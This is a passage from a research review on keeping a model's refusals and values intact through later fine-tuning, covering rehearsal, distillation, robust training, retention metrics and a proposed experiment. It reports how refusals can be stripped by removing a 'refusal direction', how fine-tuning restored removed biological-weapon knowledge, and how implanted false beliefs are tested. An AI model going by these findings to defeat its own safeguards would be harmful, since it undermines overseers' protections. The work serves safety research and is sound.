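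Learning without forgetting did surprisingly well for a method that uses no safety data, but only when little of the later data was harmful. The model answered 2.7% of harmful requests when harmful examples made up 10% of the mathematics data, and 55.6% when they made up 20%. With DER, it answered only 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful. With A-GEM, which should struggle when the two tasks conflict, the rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% with 10% harmful data.

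### Preserving refusals or teaching them again

Rehearsal could work by preserving what the model had learned or by teaching it again. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these effects in experiments on code, German summaries and science questions. They added the same 500 examples to each task's 5,000: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that looked dangerous, with helpful answers. In the exposure condition, the model trained on the supplied answers. In the distillation condition, it only had to match the original model's output scores on those answers. A third condition combined both.

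The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that it refused. The results after training are averages over three of the six task orders.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
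| No rehearsal | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation kept each model close to its starting behavior, whether that was good or bad. Exposure made Mistral much stricter than it had been before, so it is better described as new safety training than as preservation. The distillation result also helps explain why DER worked so well for Alssum and colleagues. Their stored scores came from a model they had just trained to refuse, so matching those scores meant refusing.

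Without rehearsal, the order of the tasks strongly affected how many harmful requests the models answered. Mistral ended up answering between 57.9% and 76.2%, and it answered the most when science questions came last. Llama answered 10.4% when it trained on science questions first, but an average of 47.7% when it trained on them last. With exposure and distillation together, Mistral answered between 6.2% and 8.8% in all six task orders.

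The models learned the new tasks about equally well in every condition, so task scores did not show how many harmless requests they had begun to refuse. When the rehearsed examples were half harmful and half harmless, instead of 70% harmful, those refusals fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Earlier researchers had found that removing this direction stops many models from refusing. The models that preserved it best were not the safest, which is evidence against the idea that rehearsal works by preserving it. In Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 after distillation, 0.72 after exposure and 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning without rehearsal.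 Exposure and ordinary fine-tuning changed the direction by about the same amount but had opposite effects on safety.

In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after exposure. Llama seems to have learned to refuse through some other mechanism during exposure, although the team examined only one layer, and a direction in another layer might still control refusals. The gap was smaller in Mistral, where removing the direction eliminated 32% of refusals after distillation and 19% after exposure.

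### How much rehearsal is enough

The smallest number of stored examples that clearly worked was 1% of the task data. Alssum and colleagues varied the number of stored examples for DER while training on mathematics data that was 10% harmful. The model answered 76.7% of harmful requests with no stored examples, 3.5% with 50 (1% of the task data), 2.4% with 150 (3%) and 2.3% with 250 (5%).

The model rehearsed more than that 1% suggests, because DER draws on its stored examples throughout training. The run had about 3,000 steps, so if each step used one stored example, the model would have seen each of the 50 about 60 times. A developer who adds 50 examples to a dataset and makes three passes through it should not expect the same protection.

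Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested that simpler approach by adding between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and training on the mix for three passes. They chose the safety examples at random, evenly across categories of harm, or evenly across categories but using only refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to about 58% of test prompts designed to get around its safety training.

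| Safety examples | Random | Even across categories | Even, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

The first 250 random examples, just over 1% of the data, lowered the rate by about 44 points, and the next 750 lowered it by 7 more. The model also refused more harmless requests as the number of examples grew. The main model was apparently the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, so these figures measure how many examples it takes to teach refusals during fine-tuning, and a model that already refuses might need fewer.

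Too much rehearsal may make a model less safe than a moderate amount does. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) replaced some of the task data with rehearsed examples, varying their share from zero to 30%. After mathematics training, Llama 3 answered about 23% of one set of harmful requests without rehearsal, 0.9% when rehearsal made up 10% of the data, and 8.1% when it made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that so much rehearsal data blurs the model's sense of what is safe. A simpler possible explanation is that they ran short of useful examples. They tried to draw half of the rehearsed data from requests that the model had originally answered unsafely, but these usually made up less than a tenth of the available pool.

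### Which examples to rehearse

A small share of safety data works only if the examples are well chosen. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added 1% safety data from BeaverTails while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks. The model answered 59.2% of harmful requests on average when the examples were random, and 13.7% when they were chosen by the paper's method.

The method compares the answer in the safety dataset with the model's own answer, using the model's internal activity to measure how strongly each one resembles a refusal. It picks the examples with the largest gap, on the theory that they teach the model something it lacks. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues paired every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal and varied only the requests. Training on requests that the model had answered unsafely protected it better than training on requests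 that it already refused.

Some of the drop from 59.2% to 13.7% probably came from avoiding bad answers, though. The gap is large only when the dataset's answer is a clear refusal, and many BeaverTails answers evidently are not. When Fang and colleagues rehearsed BeaverTails with its original answers, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 31.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.3% without rehearsal.

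Fang and colleagues avoided outside datasets by having each model write its own safety questions and answers, much as Robins proposed with pseudorehearsal. For Llama 3, rehearsing this data unedited left the harmful-answer rate at 5.9%, barely better than no rehearsal. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, while rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.6%, so most of the benefit again came from correcting the model's answers.

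Rehearsal can also work without correcting past failures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only harmful requests that the original model already refused, and rehearsing these still cut Mistral's harmful answers from 52.1% to 1.0%. They used ten times as large a share of safety data as Zhang and colleagues, so each easy example may have less effect.

The evidence that variety matters is weaker. Pham and colleagues found that spreading examples evenly across categories of harm lowered the rate of unsafe answers by at most four percentage points compared with random selection, and the advantage mostly shrank as the number of examples grew. They also tried choosing the most typical examples in each category, which gave 28.6% unsafe answers with 100 examples, compared with 38.7% for random selection. With 1,000 examples, this method did slightly worse than random selection (8.7% compared with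 7.1%). Typical examples may be a good choice when only a few can be used, and unusual ones may be worth adding later, but Pham and colleagues ran this method only once at each size.

Fang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their rehearsed examples, which should also have increased variety, and saw no clear improvement. None of these comparisons is between narrow and broad data, since even a random sample from a mixed safety dataset covers many kinds of harm. A better test would be to use 250 refusals about a single subject, such as fraud, as rehearsal data for one model and 250 about many subjects for another. If the theory of interference is right, the first model should keep refusing fraud but lose more of its other refusals than the second.

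### Protection without the later trainer's help

Rehearsal requires suitable data and the cooperation of whoever does the later training. A developer has both within its own pipeline. A company that fine-tunes models for customers also controls the training procedure, even though the customers supply the task data. But once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them without rehearsal. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues studied, only OLMo 2 came with its original safety data. Examples that OLMo 2 generated itself protected it about as well as that data did, so a lack of data may be less of an obstacle than getting later trainers to cooperate.

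Later trainers may also have reasons not to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold generally improved performance on the new task but greatly increased the damage to safety. A business that tunes its settings for accuracy alone could therefore choose the more damaging rate without realising it.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to make the model itself more resistant before anyone else trains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's answers. Their method considers every model that later training might produce within a certain distance, measured by how much the probabilities of answers change, and maximises the reward of the worst one. This worst model is the one that shifts the most probability towards bad answers that the original already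 gives occasionally. The calculation reduces to maximising

−λ log E[exp(−r / λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer and E is the average over the model's answers to a prompt. A small λ gives more weight to bad answers. As λ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

Suppose one model always scores 0.8, and another scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time. Under ordinary training, the second model does better because it averages 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the second model's value drops to 0.45, while the first's stays at 0.8. The occasional zero counts heavily because later training could make it common.

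Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B with both methods on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, the models trained with the robust method refused more harmful requests, and Mistral did no worse on mathematics. Mistral's safety still declined considerably on GSM8K, but more slowly than with the other method. Making a model more robust could also reduce what it gains from later training. When the team used reinforcement learning to make the models more helpful, the safer ones ended up slightly less helpful than the others.

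The clearest figures are for mathematical ability. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73% on a mathematics test before fine-tuning on code. Afterward, the conventionally trained version scored 42.3% and the robust version 64.5%, though both became equally good at coding. Both had trained on the same mathematics problems, so neither the amount nor the variety of earlier data can explain the 22-point difference. For a developer with a fixed dataset, changing the training objective may improve durability more than writing more examples.

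The method protects only against changes within the distance it was designed for. Most of the 48 fine-tuning set-ups the team tried stayed within that distance. The models' helpfulness collapsed beyond it, so someone who wants a useful model has a reason not to exceed it. Robust training also works alongside rehearsal. Mixing the model's own new answers to 5% of the safety prompts into GSM8K training preserved more safety in robustly trained models than in models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

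### Beyond refusals

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It compared six ways of fine-tuning on the same tasks, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Conditional fine-tuning adds a label such as "safe" to each prompt, and inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the prompts. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised training with pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The sixth method penalises the model for drifting from its original output probabilities.

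On prompts designed to defeat safety training, the drift penalty did not help. After mathematics training, averaged over different amounts of data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time with the penalty, 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% with ORPO. The penalty's average was the highest of the six, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the penalty as limiting the damage. After training on engineering, law or cybersecurity, the methods' rates of harmful answers were too close to tell apart. With the most mathematics data, however, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, which had nearly the same rate of harmful answers. ORPO training also included examples of unsafe answers to avoid, which ordinary fine-tuning did not.

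The team then gave the models questionnaires about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After at least 400,000 tokens of mathematics, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements expressing these traits. Those trained with ORPO or the drift penalty showed no significant change. A method that fails to protect refusals may therefore still protect other tendencies, and a method that protects refusals may fail to protect other tendencies, as happened with inoculation prompting. However, the questionnaires did not test what choices the models would make.

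The closest test of rehearsal on broader values is Khursheed and colleagues' constitution experiment, but its later training rewarded cheating, so it provides little evidence about unrelated fine-tuning. No one has tested whether mixing 1% varied examples into a coding dataset would preserve honesty or concern for animals, as a 1% mix can preserve refusals during fine-tuning on mathematics.

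## How durability should be measured

A model's score on a value test after later training means little on its own. A compassion score of 52% could mean that later training weakened a strong value, or it could be the score any competent assistant would get.

### A control and a ratio

To tell these apart, a developer needs a control, a model that never saw the value data but went through the same later training. Retention is then the share of the value model's lead over the control that survives:

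retention = (V_after − C_after) / (V_before − C_before)

Retention is (V after − C after) / (V before − C before), where V is the value model's score, C is the control's score, and "before" and "after" refer to the later training. If the value model leads by 40 points before fine-tuning on code and by 30 points afterwards, retention is 75%. Subtracting the control's score removes any change that the later training would also cause in a model without the value, such as generally better answers.

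The animal-compassion scores show why the choice of control matters when measuring retention. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's document model scored 36.4 points higher than their conversation model before later training, 6.2 points higher after 2,500 everyday examples, and 0.5 points higher after 5,000. With the conversation model as the control, retention would be 17% (6.2/36.4) after 2,500 examples and 1.4% (0.5/36.4) after 5,000. But because the conversations also taught compassion, these percentages measure how much of the documents' advantage over the conversations survived, not how much compassion survived.

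Suppose a model with no animal training had scored 30% before the everyday examples and 35% after 5,000 of them. The document model's retention would then be 17.2/46.8, or 37%. If the model with no animal training had instead scored 50% afterward, retention would be only 5%. The published scores fit either case. A model can evidently do fairly well on this test without animal documents, since in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments the control trained on urban density documents scored 44.8%, compared with 55.7% for the animal model.

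The control should train on the same number of tokens of other text. An untouched copy of the original model would be a worse control, because extra training on any documents can change how a model answers. Zhou (2026) applies a stricter standard to invented facts in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. The control trains on the same names and possible answers as the other model, but never on a sentence that connects a name to its answer. An equivalent control for honesty would train on documents about faulty kettles and tax returns in which nobody has to choose between telling the truth and hiding it. Any lead over that control would come from the honesty in the value data rather than from familiarity with the topics.

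Retention is unreliable when the initial lead is small. If a value model starts 4 points ahead and each lead could be off by 3 points, the ratio of the two leads is close to meaningless, so researchers should publish the leads as well. Percentages also compress differences near the top of the scale. Falls from 99% to 90% and from 60% to 51% are both 9 points, but the first cuts the odds of a good choice from 99:1 to 9:1, while the second cuts them only from 1.5:1 to about 1:1.

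### Equal starting points

That compression is one reason to compare value models that start with the same score. Another is that a model can score higher after fine-tuning just because it scored higher before, which may be true of Minder and colleagues' models with early reflections.

The developer also has to decide how close two models must be to count as equal. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer probabilities, which is zero for identical probabilities, was at most 0.03. But models with the same training history but different random seeds were about 0.04 apart, so two runs of the same recipe would have failed the test. The seed determines chance elements of training, such as the order of the data. A developer should therefore train one recipe several times before choosing a margin, and set the margin no tighter than the differences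 between those runs.

### Curves instead of single checkpoints

A single measurement after later training can overstate or understate durability. Zhou taught a model invented facts, trained it on about 3,000 new ones, and tracked its remaining advantage over the control in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). At widely spaced checkpoints, the lowest advantage was 1.1 to 1.5, at 250 steps. More frequent checks found a low of about 0.4 at around 100 steps, after which the advantage partly recovered, although the model never saw the old facts again.

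Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain this kind of recovery. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned, and then slowly declined. In their account, fine-tuning first pushes the model's representations of all the facts in a shared direction, towards the kind of answer the new data needs. This hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. As the model learns the new facts individually, the shared shift starts to interfere, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the lasting loss. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall declined slowly from the start.

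These experiments tested facts rather than values, but a coding dataset also requires one kind of answer, so a value might dip and recover in the same way. That might explain the small rise in the animal document model's score between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, though it is hard to tell without a control.

A developer should plot how much of the values the model retains against the number of tokens of later training, with checkpoints spaced increasingly far apart, such as at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. The run should continue well past the first few checkpoints because interference can grow faster than the distance the weights move.

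### Equal success on the new task

The number of tokens used in later fine-tuning is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because a model trained at a low learning rate may barely change. A value that survives because the model learned little is not durable. The table gives invented results for two models fine-tuned on code at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Model A: coding problems solved | Model A: retention | Model B: coding problems solved | Model B: retention |
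|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 95% | 20% | 97% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| High | 45% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Businesses fine-tune a model to make it good at a task, so retention should be compared at equal task performance. When each model solves 40% of the coding problems, model A has 80% retention and model B has 70%. Model B looks more durable at every learning rate only because it learns less code.

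Feng and colleagues avoid this error by comparing loss frontiers. They fine-tuned each model at a range of learning rates and plotted its loss on the old ability against its loss on the new task. A training recipe's frontier consists of the results that no other result from that recipe beat on both losses. One recipe is better than another where its frontier has a lower loss on the old ability for the same loss on the new task. They also plotted the old ability against general text prediction, which would show whether a recipe protected that ability but harmed the rest.

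Loss is a useful measure for small models because it shows small changes even when their scores on many tasks are close to chance. But loss on held-out text is not enough to measure a value, since a model could predict essays about honesty very well and still lie to a customer. Tests of durability should therefore also measure the model's choices.

### What to score

The charter experiment shows why testing what a model says cannot replace testing what it chooses. The conflicting examples reversed the model's choices, but Baines and colleagues found little change in chat. The model still knew the charter's rules about as well as before and recited them about as often, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the reversal. Asking about beliefs is still useful, because a model that endorses a value but no longer acts on it may need a different remedy from one that no longer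 does either.

Most of the scored choices should come from situations that appear in neither the value data nor the later fine-tuning data. Otherwise, a model could pass by repeating responses it learned for specific situations. Results for familiar and unfamiliar situations should be reported separately, since fine-tuning may erode a value in only one of them.

The test should also vary how much is lost by acting on the value, as Baines and colleagues did by raising the price of the charter's crew. For honesty, a developer could vary the size of the sale that the shop would lose by admitting the fault, from $10 to $10,000. Two models might both admit it 95% of the time at $10 but differ sharply at $1,000. If later training makes a value easier to outweigh, the change should appear first when the lost sale is large, so a test with only small sales could miss it.

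Research on implanted facts has more developed tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents containing false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and measured how deeply the models believed them. They tested whether a model applied the claim in a related task, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether the belief survived a warning that the model's training had included something false, or four rounds of argument with another model.

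The second kind of test changed the conclusions about some methods. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions usually applied it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly defended it, unless the claim was absurd. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness in models trained to accept whatever facts appear in their instructions. These models believed such facts more firmly than an ordinary model did, but gave them up when a user pushed back over several turns.

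Slocum and colleagues also tested for belief using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classed most implanted claims as true, including those that models later abandoned in argument. Probes trained specifically to find implanted claims picked out most of them, but representing a claim differently does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Probes are therefore better as supporting evidence than as the main measure.

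The team studied isolated facts and notes that values may behave differently, but its tests are easy to adapt. A developer could ask the model to write a product page from files that mention cracked kettles, then have another model argue that every shop leaves such things out. A model that resists this argument may still lose the value when its weights change, so the developer should run these tests before and after later training. It would also be useful to learn whether the earlier results predict the later ones, because a conversation takes far less compute than a fine-tuning run.

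### Savings as a test for hidden traces

If retention falls to zero, measuring savings can help to show whether the value is gone or only hidden. The developer gives the value model and the control the same small amount of value training after the later training, and compares how much each improves:

savings = (value model's gain) − (control's gain)

Measuring gains corrects for each model's starting score, though a model that starts higher may still learn at a different rate. Zhou applied this method to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging the gain in log-odds over several points in the first 16 steps of retraining. Facts that the model had once learned came back faster in all three runs. They took about 0.7 fewer steps, an 18% reduction from the roughly four steps needed to teach a new fact. A third version of the model, which had learned a wrong answer to each question, showed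 no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the question probably doesn't explain the faster relearning.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to test whether a trace remains after complete forgetting. Zhou nearly eliminated the old facts' advantage only with a training method that left the model unable to predict text properly. The two versions then scored alike because neither worked, and Zhou excluded the result.

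A model can keep a trace of its early training even after losing the ability it learned. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. A model that moved from German to French ended up predicting German text from speech with 25.9% accuracy, barely above the 25.4% it would get with the recordings shuffled. Yet models with early exposure relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. They also had an advantage over models that had started with a related language, so familiarity with similar sounds does not fully explain the effect.

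Measures of retention should not count savings, which are the reduction in training needed to relearn something the model has lost. A model that has lost its German is not a German speaker, even if it could relearn the language quickly, and the same applies to values. Savings do matter to a developer deciding whether a short refresher would be enough to restore lost values.

The size of a trace is also an unreliable measure of how much training the model once had. In three of the four language pairs that Plantinga and colleagues examined, similarity to a native model peaked at a moderate amount of first-language training and declined slowly with more.

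### Random seeds and test settings

Whether a safeguard appears durable can depend on test details that seem too small to report. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two methods for keeping a released model safe when someone fine-tunes it to do harm. The original test of one method always used the fine-tuning data in the same order. When the team shuffled the data and ran the test five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

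The other method aimed to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the original tests suggested that fine-tuning could restore little of it. The protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, the score expected from guessing. Two of the original fine-tuning set-ups had recovered nothing, and a third had reached about 45%. In a retest with five runs per set-up, all three exceeded 60% at least once. Switching from the original code to standard training software made recovery more consistent, as did raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowering it later.

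The wording around the questions also affected the results. The team put the same questions to an early version of the protected model in its usual chat format and read its full answers instead of only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any further training, so the original test had missed some of what the model knew. A value could seem lost for the same reason if fine-tuning changed how the model formats its answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even harmless fine-tuning can make safety results less consistent. A developer should test several wordings and formats before and after later training.

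Protection can also have side effects. The model without the dangerous knowledge often produced nonsense, so its score on school mathematics fell from 74% to below 5%. A study of value retention should therefore also check that the model remains useful.

An attacker can retry until something works, so the worst run is the right measure for hostile training. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own transcripts will probably do it only once or twice, so the average and the range matter more. In both cases, each training run counts as one data point. Brazilek and Tidmarsh put the standard error of a typical compassion score at about 0.3 points, based on asking the 26 questions 30 times. This figure covers chance variation in one model's answers to those questions, but a second training run or a different set of questions could move the score by much more.

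Qi and colleagues also recommend that claims of durability specify the changes they cover. Others can check a claim that a value is durable only if it includes details such as "the model kept 70% of its lead after 30 million tokens of supervised Python training, averaged over five runs at three learning rates."

### An experiment to separate volume from spread

Slocum and colleagues separated the amount of training data from its breadth for implanted facts, but they did not train the models further afterward. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about a fact, but made them much better at using it in related problems. The researchers also fixed the number of training steps and varied the number of unique documents. For plausible facts,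 a much smaller set repeated many times worked about as well. For one implausible fact, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

The same approach could test the durability of honesty. A developer would build nine datasets for a public 7-billion-parameter base model, crossing three volumes with three levels of spread. A "situation" here means a distinct combination of subject, relationship and reason to lie, so a reworded kettle dilemma does not count as a new one. With documents of about 500 tokens, the number per situation would be:

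| Unique value tokens | 100 situations | 1,000 situations | 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The smaller sets of situations should be random subsets of the larger ones. The same language model should write all the documents, because the choice of writer can affect the results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used identical templates with two writers, and the model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7% on compassion, while the one trained on Grok 4 Fast's scored 37.3%, though they trained only one model on each set.

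Nine models would train on each of their value documents once, spread evenly through a stage of 1 billion tokens, with neutral text making up the rest. This keeps repetition and timing the same across those models. A tenth model would train on 5 million tokens about 1,000 situations, repeated ten times, to test whether repetition can replace unique text. The control would train on 50 million tokens about the same subjects without any honesty content. Because a larger volume of value text also takes up a larger share of the stage, this design cannot separate the effects of volume and share.

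To match the starting scores, all the models would have the same assistant training, followed by a short top-up of new conversations about the 100 situations that every dataset shares. The top-up would end when a model gave honest answers to, say, 90% of new questions about those situations, and the control would receive neutral conversations of similar length. Stopping the value training itself at a set score wouldn't work, because the models with the most data might reach that score after training on only a fraction of it. The main comparison would use the shared situations, where the scores match. Models trained on few situations may start lower on unfamiliar ones, so those results would need to include the raw leads alongside retention.

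The models being compared should all have the same number of rounds of value training. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), each time a network returned to an earlier task, later training on other tasks made it forget less of that task, until it forgot almost nothing. Alternating between value data and other data could therefore make a value more durable, regardless of how much value data there is or how broad it is.

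Five repeats of the 11 conditions, each with a new seed and a new sample of situations, would produce 55 starting models. Each would then go through four kinds of later training at three learning rates, for a total of 660 runs:

- supervised training on code
- supervised training on everyday instructions
- reinforcement learning on code, with rewards only for passing protected tests
- supervised training on sales conversations, 2% of which show the seller hiding a fault

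If each supervised run used 100 million tokens, the experiment would need about 110 billion tokens of training, a little more than Olmo 3's midtraining, plus the reinforcement learning.

The four views predict different results:

| View | Retention across the nine datasets | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Volume protects | Rises with unique tokens, even when the number of situations stays the same | The tenth model does worse than one with 50 million unique tokens, if only unique text counts |
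| Spread protects | Rises with the number of situations, even when the number of tokens stays the same | Rewordings add little |
| Timing matters more than amount | Differs little, because every model saw the data at the same stage | Moving the same data into pretraining helps more than enlarging it |
| Later training decides | Differs little between datasets, but greatly between kinds of later training | After the sales conversations, every model ends up close to the control |

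If the theory of interference is right, retention should also vary less between kinds of later training in the models trained on more situations.

Similar retention across all nine datasets would fit either of the last two views in the table. To test timing directly, the developer could pretrain 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with the middle dataset spread through pretraining and some with it added at the end. Models without the value data would serve as controls, and the starting scores would again have to match.

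Five repeats should be enough to find large effects. If retention typically varied by 10 percentage points between runs, comparing all the models at one volume with all those at another would reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. Comparing one dataset with another would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

A smaller laboratory could keep only the four corners of the grid and the control, with five repeats, two kinds of later training and three learning rates. This design would take 150 runs and could still detect a difference of about 13 points between the two volumes of text. It could also show whether a hundredfold increase in text helps when all of it concerns the same 100 situations.
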